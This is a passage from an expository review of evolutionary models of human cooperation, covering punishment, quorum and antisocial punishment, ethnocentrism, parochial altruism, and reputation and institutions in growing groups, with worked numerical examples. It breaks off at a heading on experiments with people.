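With four punishers, defectors earn the least, so people who copy higher earners will stop defecting. But they will also stop punishing, because cooperators who don't punish earn 0.4 more than punishers. Once only one punisher remains, defectors save more by not contributing than they lose in fines, so they earn the most and cooperation collapses.

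In the last row of the table, nobody defects, so punishers have nothing to pay for and earn as much as the other cooperators. Their earnings then differ only when someone fails to contribute by mistake. If 1% of contributions fail this way, a punisher in a group of ten pays about 0.02 per round to fine others, whereas contributing costs 1, which a defector in the same group would save. Once punishers are common, then, punishing is a far smaller handicap than contributing. In a group of 1,000, however, the same punisher faces about ten lapses per round and pays 2.0, which is everything a member gains from full cooperation. The handicap in large groups therefore depends heavily on whether the cost of each act of punishment stays the same as the group grows.

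Punishers could also punish cooperators who fail to punish. Others would then have to punish those who neglect to do that, and so on, but each further level of punishment is needed less often and so lowers the punisher's payoff less. If 1% of contributions fail, punishers act on one contribution in a hundred. If they neglect 1% of those cases, anyone who punishes the neglect acts on only one contribution in ten thousand. Henrich and Boyd (2001) use this decline to argue that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can keep punishment stable.

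### Cooperation "or anything else"

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) is the classic treatment, and begins with a model in which defectors contribute after being punished. According to the summary in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015), punishment and cooperation both disappear if punishing leaves the punisher worse off in the long run. If punishers gain more from their own share of the extra contributions than they lose by punishing, then punishers, non-punishing cooperators and defectors can coexist. Rare punishers do well because they turn defectors into contributors. As punishers become common, cooperators who don't punish free-ride on their efforts, and as these free-riders spread, defecting becomes advantageous again. This kind of punishment can therefore increase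 from a low level but, as Henrich and Boyd note, only to a modest one.

Punishment is harder to sustain in larger groups because each punisher has more defectors to punish. One punisher is also enough to make every defector in the group cooperate, so additional punishers lose fitness without increasing cooperation.

Boyd and Richerson then let punishers also punish cooperators who did not punish. This removes the advantage of second-order free-riding, but it enforces any rule equally well. Suppose a group of ten requires each member to burn food worth 1 point every round, and everyone fines both those who refuse and those who fail to fine them. With the fines used above, a member who refuses saves 1 and loses 4.5. A member who burns the food but declines to fine someone else saves 0.2 and loses at least 4. The rule persists because the fines exceed the savings, even though everyone would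 be better off without it. It would be even more stable in a group of 100, where refusing would bring fines of 49.5.

Punishment can thus sustain harmful norms as securely as useful ones. It turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem with a vast number of stable outcomes, some of them worse than no cooperation. A community's strict enforcement of a norm is therefore no evidence that the norm benefits its members.

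Krasnow and colleagues doubt that people punish non-punishers often enough for this model to describe them. If they are right, both harmful and beneficial norms are less secure than the model implies, since both depend on punishing non-punishers.

### Competition between groups

If punishment can stabilise any behaviour, it cannot by itself explain why cooperative norms are so common. Boyd and Richerson explain this by competition between groups, as in their tribal hypothesis. In 2003, they and the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles modelled how this competition could sustain punishers. In the model, each group contains defectors, cooperators and punishers. Members tend to copy whoever earns more, and groups with more cooperation tend to defeat and replace the others.

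Competition between groups does not easily sustain contributions without punishment, because defectors have the same advantage over contributors within a group however common contributors are. It sustains punishment much more easily, because punishers are at almost no disadvantage once they are common. A modest advantage in contests between groups can then offset the remaining disadvantage, and the punishers keep everyone else contributing. In the simulations, competition between groups sustained cooperation in much larger groups with punishment than without it.

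The model also favours large groups by assuming that a punisher's total cost depends on the share of members who defect, not on their number. In the earlier example, the cost of imposing each fine would then fall as the group grew, and a punisher among 1,000 members would pay 0.02 per round instead of 2.0. This assumption may be reasonable if punishing means joining in general disapproval, which takes little more effort in a large group than in a small one, but it is less reasonable if punishers have to confront offenders one by one.

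Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, tried to build a model that doesn't rely on the destruction of losing groups. Punishment in this model is ostracism. The simulation starts with 20 groups of 20 selfish agents, who work only as much as the risk of expulsion makes worthwhile. Mutation then introduces cooperators, who always work, and punishers, who always work and also expel shirkers. Expelled agents live alone at a loss until a group admits them.

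Within a single group, punishers can deter shirking only while they are numerous. For example, if expulsion is three times as bad for an agent as working, selfish agents stop shirking altogether once roughly two-thirds of the group are punishers. Below that level, cooperators increase relative to punishers, and selfish agents shirk more and eventually take over. But this takeover also eliminates the cooperators who undermined the punishers. When many groups were linked by migration, all three types persisted. In 25 runs of 30,000 periods, the population ended up with roughly equal numbers of selfish agents, cooperators and punishers.

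Some competition between groups remains even here, since a group that shrinks below six members disbands and migrants from the most populous groups take its place. Each punisher watches one randomly chosen member per period, so each punisher's workload does not grow with the size of the group.

### Punishing only with company

In both of these models, a lone punisher in a large group of defectors has little chance of success. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, let punishers find out whether there are others in the group before they act. When a group forms, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal that it is ready to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers contribute and jointly punish anyone who does not. Otherwise they neither contribute nor punish, and lose only what they gave up to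 signal. After being punished, defectors contribute too, though everyone still fails to contribute 10% of the time.

Punishers also lose less when they act together, because a target who faces several people is less likely to fight back. In the main version of the model, a lone punisher would lose 1.5 times as much payoff by punishing one defector as a group member loses by contributing. Four punishers together lose 0.375 times the payoff lost by contributing, or about 0.09 times each.

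Punishment survives second-order free-riding in this model because in some groups every punisher is indispensable. If the quorum is four and a group has exactly four punishers, any one who stops punishing ends cooperation in the group and is worse off. In groups with five or more, punishers do worse than those who free-ride on them, and in groups with fewer than four, signaling reduces their payoff and achieves nothing. The population settles at the mixture where these gains and losses balance. Cooperators who never punish can enter this mixture, but they replace the remaining defectors, and punishers stay about as common as before.

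The groups in the main version had 18 members and lasted 25 rounds on average. Among unrelated members, punishers could persist once they were common enough but could not spread when rare. With a relatedness of 0.07, the higher of the two estimates for foraging peoples, rare punishers could spread if each needed one to three others to join in and a contribution was worth four times its cost, but not if it was worth only twice its cost. Rare punishers could also spread in groups of 72 and at lower relatedness if the ratio of benefit to cost was somewhat higher. Even a quorum of four in a group of 18 produced about two-thirds of the gains that higher quorums could achieve.

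A group of 72 is still small. By a rough calculation from the model's figures, with a benefit of four times the cost, four punishers no longer recover their costs in groups of more than about 185, because they have too many lapses to punish. A quorum that grew with the group would solve this problem, since the cost to each punisher would be negligible if 400 members of a group of 1,800 punished together. But rare punishers would almost never find 399 others in their group, and Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found that punishers with a high quorum cannot take over from those with a lower one. Their model therefore explains well how punishment could begin in groups of a few dozen, but it is a poor explanation of how punishment could keep up as a group grew into the thousands.

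Roberts objects that if people can agree to punish, they could agree to cooperate instead, which would make punishment redundant. But Roberts underrates how hard it is to keep an agreement to cooperate. Each member gains by breaking a promise to contribute, whereas a punisher loses by backing out when the group has exactly enough punishers to meet the quorum. The behaviour in the model also resembles that of real people, since Molleman, Koelle and colleagues (2019) found that people most often prefer to punish if somebody else does too.

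### Punishing some of the time

Krasnow and colleagues make the strongest case for punishment in larger groups, without relying on a quorum or competition between groups. They argue that earlier models overstated the burden of punishing by requiring each punisher to punish every defector every time. In their simulations, each agent punishes any given defector with a probability that can evolve to anywhere from 0 to 100%. The probability of contributing without any threat evolves separately, so agents can contribute and leave the punishing to others.

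If each of the other 24 members of a group of 25 punishes a defector with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 92%. In a group of 1,000, each member would need to punish with a probability of only 0.23% to keep that chance at 90%. A defector receives a little over two punishments on average in both groups. If the share of defectors is also the same, each member punishes about equally often in both groups, which answers the objection that punishers in large groups have too many people to punish.

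Punishing benefits the punisher in these simulations because it gets others to contribute. An agent remembers who has punished it and contributes whenever one of those punishers is in its group. The punisher loses 1 with each punishment and the target loses only 0.9, so agents cannot gain simply by harming their competitors. A contributor gives up 1, and every member of the group receives between 0.2 and 1. If each member receives 0.8 and the punisher and its target can expect to meet another 50 times, a single punishment can bring the punisher up to 40. Other members benefit too, but the punisher's own share is more than enough to make up for what it lost by punishing.

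The simulations ran for 10,000 generations with groups of 5 to 25. In groups of 20 with a benefit of 0.8 per member, agents evolved to punish only about 10% of defections, yet at least 90% of agents contributed. When agents could not remember who had punished them, willingness to punish almost always fell to zero. Punishment evolved to higher levels when agents kept moving between overlapping groups than when they stayed in one group for life, because punishers met more defectors whom they could get to contribute. This suggests that punishment does not need a fixed group of familiar partners, although agents must still meet again and recognise one another.

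Two features of the design favor the larger groups, however. Each population consisted of ten groups regardless of group size, so a given pair met as often in large groups as in small ones. Each contribution also gave a fixed amount to every member, so the project became more productive as groups grew. At 0.8 per member, a contribution of 1 produced a total of 4 in a group of five and 20 in a group of 25. Differences in this benefit accounted for about 80% of the variation in how readily agents contributed without a threat, while group size accounted for about 3%. If a contribution instead produced a total of 3 at every group size, the punisher's share would be 3/n per meeting. With 50 meetings to come, punishing would stop covering its cost at n = 150. The limit would be lower still if pairs also met less often in larger populations.

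Roberts reaches a similar condition by another route. Suppose the group multiplies contributions by k and splits them equally, and a punisher pays p to impose a loss of q. If defectors increase their contributions until the extra net cost equals the loss they suffered, each unit spent on punishing returns

(q/p) × k/(n − k)

to the punisher. In a typical laboratory game, three people share doubled contributions and each unit spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. The return is then 6, so there is no second-order dilemma at all. With the same multiplier, however, the return falls to 1 in a group of eight and to about 0.06 in a group of 100. Small laboratory groups therefore say little about whether punishment would pay in large ones.

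These limits could be higher when a project becomes more productive as more people take part. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Increasing returns to scale* that punishers can dominate the population if the extra productivity is large enough. Productivity may rise this way in defence against a common enemy, but that seems less likely in a fishery or an irrigation canal, where the resource is limited.

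### Punishment among neighbours

A population can also grow while everyone continues to deal with a few neighbours. Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, simulated between 10,000 and 160,000 players on a square grid. Each played a two-person dilemma with eight neighbours and sometimes copied a more successful one. In one version, punishers fined neighbours who defected against them. In the other, they fined only defectors two steps away, who might be exploiting their neighbours. (This kind of indirect punishment depends on location and uses no reputations.)

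Where cooperation would have died out without punishment, the better method depended on the cost of each act of punishment. With a fine of 0.2, relative to a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, indirect punishment did better at costs below about 0.04 and produced full cooperation below 0.02. At higher costs, direct punishment was more robust. Cooperation disappeared at a cost of about 0.10 under indirect punishment and 0.15 under direct punishment. On this grid, cooperators survive by forming clusters. A defector at the edge of a cluster has more punishers two steps away than adjacent to it, so indirect punishment subjects it to more fines, but punishers also incur the cost of punishing more often.

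Larger fines did not always promote cooperation. When each indirect punishment cost 0.03, a fine of 0.1 was enough to establish cooperation. As the fine rose further, second-order free-riders replaced the punishers, and cooperation returned only when the fine exceeded 0.58.

These simulations are good evidence that punishment can work even when N is large, but they provide no evidence about large n, because no agent has more than eight partners or more than sixteen others to punish.

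### Punishing the contributors

Almost every model so far allows players to punish only defectors. But people can also punish those who contribute, which is called antisocial punishment. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found it to be widespread in experiments. Many of the models' results no longer hold when it is included.

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) showed in a model that punishers can become established if people are free to stay out of the shared project. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) extended this kind of model to allow every combination of punisher and target. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection often favoured substantial antisocial punishment. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior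 in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), most antisocial punishers in this game have stayed out of the project. By fining contributors, they prevent cooperators from spreading among them.

McCabe (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, applied the same test to the quorum model. Coordinated punishers could still invade a population of defectors who never punished, but not one whose defectors coordinated to punish contributors. Boyd and Richerson's work would lead one to expect this, because "do not contribute" is a rule that punishment can uphold like any other, and a quorum of defectors has the same economies of scale as a quorum of cooperators.

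This seriously weakens the claim that punishment explains the origin of cooperation. The claim that punishment can maintain cooperation in a group where most members already contribute is less affected, because a few defectors would struggle to form a quorum of their own.

García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, found conditions under which punishment of defectors survives even when players can also punish contributors. Players can pay into a fund that fines defectors, an "antisocial" fund that fines contributors, both or neither, and then decide whether to contribute to the project. They can also stay out. When players could not see which funds existed, antisocial funds reduced cooperation and made players somewhat more likely to stay out. When players could see the funds and adjust their behavior, antisocial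 funds almost never survived. The population settled into a mixture of players who supported the fund against defectors and opportunists who contributed only when that fund existed. In groups of five, about 23% of players supported the fund, so it existed in 73% of groups.

The fund persists because opportunists stop contributing without it. The only supporter in a group therefore gains more by paying for the fund than by leaving it to others. If supporting the fund costs γ and each member's net gain when everyone contributes is g, the equilibrium share of opportunists in groups of n is (γ/g)^(1/(n − 1)). With the simulations' values of γ = 0.7 and g = 2, the share of supporters falls to about 1% in groups of 100. About 65% of these groups would still establish a fund, and this percentage barely falls as groups grow larger.

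This solution to the problem of size depends on a single supporter being able to maintain the threat against everyone by giving up the same 0.7, however large the group. If that loss instead rose in proportion to group size, from 0.7 for five members, it would exceed the gain from cooperation in any group of 15 or more, and nobody would accept it.

Retaliation also threatens enforcement. Unlike antisocial punishment in general, it comes from people who have been punished. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* cites work in which the possibility of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. Roberts models retaliation by assuming that the punisher and the target end up losing equal amounts. Punishing then returns 2 for every unit spent in a group of three, but only 1 in a group of four. Without retaliation,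 the return doesn't fall to 1 until the group reaches eight.

Successful enforcement can still leave a group poorer. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) points out that higher contributions need not mean higher welfare, because punishment imposes costs on both the punisher and the punished. The quorum model avoids this problem by assuming that joint punishment has a low cost, which is another reason that assumption matters so much.

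### What has to hold as groups grow

Punishment can survive in larger groups only if each punisher's total loss from punishing stays roughly constant as the number of potential offenders grows. This can happen if punishers lose less with each act of punishment, as in the 2003 model, or if members share the work, as in the simulations by Krasnow and colleagues. Punishment fails if a few people have to confront every offender and lose a fixed amount each time. If punishers act only for their own benefit, their share of what each new contributor produces must also not shrink too far.

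Detection is an easier condition to overlook, because most of these models assume that punishers know who defected. The ostracism model shows why it matters. If 40% of members are punishers and each watches one other member, the chance that at least one of them is watching a given member is about a third, whether the group has 20 members or 1,000. But if a group of 1,000 has only four punishers, the chance is 0.4%, and the fine would have to be about 250 times the gain from defecting to deter anyone. The small minorities of punishers that suffice in some models can therefore deter defection only if they learn about offenders from other people or from records.

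Competition between groups becomes less effective as the groups get larger, unless something keeps them different. If 20% of a population are punishers, random groups of ten will typically differ from that average by about 13 percentage points, but random groups of 1,000 will differ by only about one. There are also fewer competitors, since 10,000 people can form 1,000 groups of ten but only ten groups of 1,000. Shared customs can preserve larger differences, as Richerson and Boyd suppose, but a single population that contains everyone has no rival group.

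Coordination is the condition that bears most directly on whether institutions are needed. Punishers in a small group can signal to one another, but in a large group they need a way to learn that enough others will act, and would-be defectors need to know this too. The visible fund in the model by García and Traulsen gives both groups this information and also limits antisocial punishment. The fund has contributors, a rule about whom to fine and a public sign that it exists, so it is already a simple institution by the stricter definition, although its supporters create it out of self-interest and no central authority imposes it.

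## Models of in-group bias and reputation

In-group bias and reputation both direct help towards some people and away from others. Neither requires anyone to give up resources to punish others, so they mostly avoid the sacrifice that limits punishment in large groups. Helpers need only a reliable cue to who deserves help. But selfish people can have the group's accent, and people can disagree about which conduct deserves a good reputation.

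### Tags on a grid

The best-known model of in-group bias is in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod. Its simulated agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent has one of four visible tags and two inherited rules, one for whether to help neighbours who share its tag and one for whether to help those who don't. Ethnocentric agents help only neighbours with their own tag, universal cooperators help all neighbours, selfish agents help none, and "traitors" help only neighbours with other tags.

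In each round, a new agent with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Every agent then plays a donation game with the neighbours in the four adjacent cells. An agent's chance of reproducing starts at 0.12. Each time it helps a neighbour, its own chance falls by 0.01 and the neighbour's rises by 0.03. Offspring occupy an adjacent empty cell and inherit the parent's tag and rules, each of which has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying. After 2,000 rounds, about 75% of agents are ethnocentric, 15% help everyone, 8% are selfish and 2% are traitors.

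The grid contributes more to this result than the tags do. Without tags, about 80% of agents still cooperate. With four tags but randomly chosen partners, about 86% help nobody and only 10% are ethnocentric. Cooperation succeeds on the grid because offspring stay close to their parents. About three-quarters of encounters are between agents descended from the same immigrant, so help goes mostly to agents that have inherited the same helpful rule. If offspring are placed in random cells, cooperation collapses.

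The tag serves as a rough sign of kinship, since a neighbour with the same tag has an 89% chance of being a relative. Agents that can recognise relatives directly outcompete ethnocentric agents, ending up with 76% of the population to the ethnocentrics' 16%. The model therefore explains favouritism towards kin better than favouritism towards strangers with the same tag. In a well-mixed population, agents can infer little from another agent's tag, because selfish agents can carry it too.

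Group size also matters more than population size here. Doubling the grid hardly changes the outcome, but enlarging each agent's neighbourhood does. Ethnocentric agents do best with six neighbours, and with sixteen they do only as well as selfish agents.

Cooperation in this model doesn't require agents to favour their own tag. When the only types are universal cooperators and selfish agents, the cooperators outnumber the selfish by more than ten to one. Ethnocentric agents overtake universal cooperators after about 300 rounds, when the grid fills up and clusters with different tags meet. At these borders, an ethnocentric agent gains 0.03 from a universal cooperator and gives nothing back. In-group bias thus spreads in this model largely by exploiting universal cooperators. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups.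 A rough calculation gives the same result. With tags, about a fifth of encounters are between groups and most agents refuse to help in them, which lowers overall cooperation to about 75%, compared with 80% without tags.

### Altruism and war

Agents in the grid model withhold help from outsiders but don't attack them. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) examines whether hostility to outsiders could explain sacrifice for insiders. It simulates 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 members of the same generation. Individuals inherit two traits, which make them either altruistic or not and either tolerant or parochial. Each altruist contributes 0.01 to a project that produces 0.02 for the group to share, so it gets back less than 0.001 from its own contribution. Tolerant individuals gain 0.001 from each tolerant member of another group they meet peacefully,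 up to a total of 0.026. Parochial individuals are hostile to other groups and forgo this gain. Only "parochial altruists", who are both parochial and altruistic, are willing to fight.

In every generation, each group meets another. The more parochial members they have, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile, and hostility is more likely to lead to war if one side has many more fighters. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the larger force wins, some of the losing group's survivors also die, in proportion to the imbalance. If the gap in the share of fighters is 20 percentage points, for example, half of them die. The winners' offspring then take the vacant places. Each generation, a quarter of individuals migrate to a random group.

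The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of individuals were altruists and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. Neither trait could become common without the other. A parochial altruist would have done better by giving up either trait, but groups with more of these fighters tended to defeat groups with fewer. War killed 3.6% of the population per generation in the warlike state, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

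With the model's payoffs, a population of parochial altruists does worse than one of tolerant, selfish people, even apart from the deaths and despite cooperating more within its groups. Each parochial altruist gains 0.01 from the shared project after subtracting their own contribution, while each tolerant, selfish person gains 0.026 from peaceful contact with another group. A population of tolerant altruists would do best, at 0.036 each, but tolerant altruists lose out to selfish members of their own groups.

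Parochial altruism also became less common when Choi and Bowles made groups larger or migration more frequent, because both changes make groups more alike. They acknowledge that there is no evidence that genes for altruism or parochialism exist, and that upbringing can redirect or override people's parochialism. The model therefore shows that altruism and hostility could have evolved together, but it gives no reason to think that people today cannot have one without the other.

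### Repeated interaction and group competition together

Altruists in the previous model help their group unconditionally, so it doesn't test reciprocity. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated interaction and group competition, first separately and then together. Each population had 40 groups of 24 individuals. Two partners took turns giving each other any part of an endowment of 1, and the recipient got twice the amount given. A strategy consisted of a first gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift.

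"Escalating" reciprocators give a little more than they received, so two of them soon reach full cooperation. "De-escalating" reciprocators give a little less, and two of them end up giving nothing. "Ambiguous" reciprocators give more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one, and two of them settle at an intermediate level of giving.

Repeated interaction alone failed to sustain cooperation once ambiguous strategies were possible, even when pairs met 1,000 times. An example with two kinds of escalating player shows why. Gifts double in value for the recipient, and both kinds return 1 for a gift of 1, but lenient players give 0.8 to a partner who gave nothing, while strict players give only 0.2. For gifts in between, the response rises linearly. Among themselves, players of both kinds always give 1 and earn 1, so selection favors neither and their numbers drift. A mutant might then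 copy the players around it, except that it returns 0.9 for a gift of 1. Among lenient players, the mutant settles at giving about 0.90 and receiving about 0.98, so it earns 1.06. Among strict players it earns only 0.86. If lenient players become common by drift, the mutant can spread, and de-escalating players later replace it.

This result casts doubt on the premise that reciprocity is reliable among familiar partners, since these pairs had ample opportunity to get to know each other. However, players in the simulations responded only to their partner's last gift, so strategies such as win-stay lose-shift, which also depend on the player's own last move, were not available.

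Group competition alone supported cooperation only under a narrow combination of conditions. Migration had to be low, the richer group had to be very likely to win, and people could not migrate after earning the gains from cooperation but before their group competed, because they would take those gains to other groups. Winning groups can also end up competing with their own descendants, which are just as cooperative. Efferson and colleagues therefore argue that establishing the effect of war on evolution requires knowing which ancestral groups fought each other and who died, as well as how often they fought and how many people died. This weakens the support that archaeological death rates give to Choi and Bowles's argument.

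Repeated interaction and competition between groups together often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects, even when two-thirds of each group migrated every generation. Repetition makes both full cooperation and mutual refusal stable, though cooperation is fragile. Competition then favours cooperative groups and stops ambiguous strategies from taking over. It had this effect even though differences between groups made up only 4–7% of the total variation in strategies.

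The strategies that evolved were cooperative towards insiders and uncooperative towards outsiders. Players began with large gifts to insiders and then increased them, but began with small gifts to outsiders and then reduced them. Encounters with outsiders had little effect on reproduction, so selection on how players treated outsiders was weak. This treatment was milder than the hostility in Choi and Bowles's model, because outsiders still received something.

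Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in a single-encounter version of the game with members of two horticultural groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart and had no memory of fighting each other. This result supports the combined model, but it comes from only two groups, whose present customs could also have produced it. The model also explains only cooperation within groups that have rivals, and not how that cooperation could extend between groups.

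### Reputation as a cheap punishment

Reputation is the usual candidate for extending reciprocity to strangers. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modeled how it could sustain a shared project. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute. They then meet in random pairs and decide whether to help each other, knowing who contributed. If people help contributors and refuse to help free-riders, contributing can be stable.

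Suppose that a contribution of 1 again produces 3 for the group, and that helping someone in the second stage costs 1 and gives the recipient 3. A free-rider still saves less than 1, however large the group. If others then refuse to help, the free-rider loses 3, or a net 2 if they also save 1 by helping nobody in return. Either loss is larger than the saving from free-riding, so the penalty is large enough to deter it, provided that people know who contributed.

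Withholding help, unlike imposing a fine, saves the punisher 1 unit of payoff. Nobody gains by leaving the punishment to others, so second-order free-riding seems to disappear. But if people judge each other only by contributions to the project, someone can contribute, receive help and never help anyone. Such people spread, and once few people help, the threat of withholding help no longer deters free-riders. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) found that a stable rule has to judge how people act both in the project and when deciding whether to help. It also found that a few people who follow such a rule cannot spread among defectors, so reputation, like many forms of punishment, maintains cooperation better than it starts it.

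People also need to agree about reputations. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben because she saw him free-ride. Carl, who didn't see Ben free-ride, thinks Ann has treated him unfairly and refuses to help her. Someone who thinks well of Ann may then blame Carl. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) describes how such disagreements can erode reputations until cooperation collapses. A public source of reputations avoids this problem if people trust it. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) modelled an institution that issues reputation scores, and found that trust in it can spread as people imitate one another, depending on the institution's size and how much antisocial behaviour it tolerates.

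### When local and global reputations conflict

Even perfect agreement about what people did may not be enough to sustain large-scale cooperation, because people belong to several groups at once. An official who gives a cousin a job is loyal to the family but unfair to everyone else. Schnell and Muthukrishna extended Panchanathan and Boyd's model to include such conflicts. Each person belongs to a local group within a global one. In the first stage, people can contribute to a local project, a global project or neither. In the second, they decide whom to help within their local group, based on reputation.

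One case has 25 people in five local groups of five. Each contribution costs the contributor 1. A contribution to the global project produces 3, shared equally among all 25 people (0.12 each). A contribution to a local project produces 2, shared equally among the group's five members (0.40 each). Each person gains 3 − 1 = 2 if everyone contributes globally, but only 2 − 1 = 1 if everyone contributes locally.

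Suppose that all five members of one local group switch to their local project and agree to help only those who do the same. Each receives 2 from the local project and 2.4 from the 20 people who still contribute globally. After contributing 1, each is left with 3.4. The table shows what happens as more groups switch. It leaves out the help that members give one another, which is worth the same in every group.

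| Local groups that have switched | Gain per person in those groups | Gain per person in the others | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

If the members of a group switch together from the global project to their local one, each gains 1.4, whatever the other groups do. Each gets 2 from the local project and loses the 0.6 that the group's own contributions returned through the global one. But if every group switches, everyone ends up with half of what they started with. The groups then face a social dilemma with one another, even though every individual is contributing to a project.

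Reputation cannot prevent this outcome, because the people who decide whether to help a switcher are in the same local group and benefit from the switch. Once a group has switched, reputation makes the change harder to reverse. Schnell and Muthukrishna write that "cooperation at one scale can be considered defection at another". In this case, a member who contributes to the global project now looks like a free-rider and gets no help.

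A local group gains nothing by switching only if a global contribution produces more than a local contribution does times the number of local groups. In the example, a global contribution would have to produce more than 10, but it produces 3. If the population grew to 1,000 while local groups stayed at five people, there would be 200 groups, and a global contribution would have to produce more than 400. Population size therefore matters here even if everyone knows what everyone else did.

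This conclusion depends on people helping only members of their local group. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) object in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* that people also exchange help with outsiders, who have good reason to reward contributions to the global project. In an experiment where people often met members of other groups, outsiders rewarded those who contributed to the global project more than those who contributed to their local group.

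In the worked example, suppose that outsiders refuse to help anyone who switches to contributing locally, and that switchers refuse to help them in return. A switcher then loses 2 in each encounter with an outsider, which is the 3 gained from being helped minus the 1 given up by helping. Since switching gains each person 1.4, it leaves people worse off overall when more than 70% of their encounters are with outsiders. If people met at random, 83% of encounters would be with outsiders, so global cooperation would be safe. If help were worth 6 to the recipient instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 28%. Global cooperation therefore depends on how much people need help from outsiders, as well as how often they meet them.

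Schnell and Muthukrishna answer in *Reply to Gross et al* (2024) that a local group is, by definition, the people someone interacts with most. They agree that global cooperation would be more stable if people dealt mostly with outsiders, but consider this unrealistic. They add that local cooperation can take over if only about a quarter of encounters are with like-minded people. That figure comes from a case in which global contributions produce 5 and receiving help is worth 2. In the worked example, where help is worth more, their formula requires nearly 60% of a local group to switch together, because those who switch lose help from everyone who doesn't.

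The two sides therefore disagree more about how people live than about theory. Schnell and Muthukrishna's claim that local reputation undermines global cooperation under "arguably all realistic conditions" is too strong, since many people depend on employers, customers and suppliers outside their own circle. But their model is a serious objection to the idea that better information about conduct is enough to make reputation work at any scale, because people also have to care about the same conduct.

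### How institutions can strengthen reputation

Reputation can also fail when the temptation to cheat is strong and few people would find out. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) argues that institutions can solve such problems even when people care only weakly about their reputations. Its example is villagers in rural Japan who needed to protect communal forests from overuse. Each villager gained by taking too much, and others could rarely check, so the villagers hired detectives to catch and fine offenders. The detectives could have taken bribes, but villagers were likely to notice, and a corrupt detective would lose a good name. Reputation could therefore keep the detectives honest more easily than it could keep villagers from overusing the forest.

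In the model, long-lived "actors" meet a succession of strangers. In half of the rounds, on average, a stranger decides whether to trust the actor based on the actor's reputation. Being trusted adds 2 to the actor's payoff, and the actor can then either reciprocate, which lowers that payoff, or cheat. In the other rounds, the actor can contribute to an institution that monitors these encounters and fines cheats. The actor's only benefit from contributing is a better reputation. In the main simulations, contributing lowers the actor's payoff by a third as much as reciprocating does, and future strangers are three times as likely to learn of it (75% instead of 25%), so it is nine times as effective at protecting the actor's reputation per unit of payoff given up.

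Actors differ in patience, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a reward of 1 in the next round. Suppose that reciprocating lowers an actor's payoff by 0.75. Without an institution, an actor would need a patience of 3 to find it worthwhile, which is impossible. Contributing to the institution lowers the payoff by 0.25 and requires a patience of only about 0.4. If nearly everyone contributes, and the institution turns each unit it receives into 3 units of fines and monitoring, the patience needed to reciprocate falls to about 0.6. If it turns each unit into only a third of a unit, the required patience stays above 2 and everyone still cheats.

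An institution can therefore amplify reputation but not replace it. Too few people contribute if the population is impatient, and an inefficient institution wastes contributions. Enough contributors must also go on to reciprocate for strangers to trust them. Where people already cooperate easily, the institution reduces their payoffs by up to 1% in the simulations.

The incentives in this model do not weaken as the population grows, because the quality of information about people's conduct stays fixed, as it does with Kandori's labels. That assumption is more plausible for a few detectives than for everyone in a large society, because a few people are easier to watch.

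The model has no competing groups, so it does not resolve the conflict between local and global reputations. A detective who lets a cousin off may lose standing in the village but gain it in the family. If the family's help is worth more than the village's, concern for reputation encourages corruption. In the worked case with 25 people, an institution could protect the global project by fining local contributors more than 1.4 each. This works only if the people who collect the fines care more about their standing in the whole population than in their own local group.

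Reputation can extend cooperation well beyond people who know each other. How far depends on whose good opinion people need, and trade, migration and public records can extend it further. In-group bias is more firmly limited to the group, because the rule that directs help to insiders also withholds it from everyone else. A group can include millions of people, as a nation does, but a shared label gives them no reason to cooperate unless something else, such as kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, makes members likely to help in return.

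## Experiments and field studies with people

Models show which conditions cooperation needs, but only evidence about people can show how often those conditions hold. Experiments can change a group's size while keeping almost everything else the same, whereas field and historical studies cover people with far more to lose.

### Size and the return to contributing

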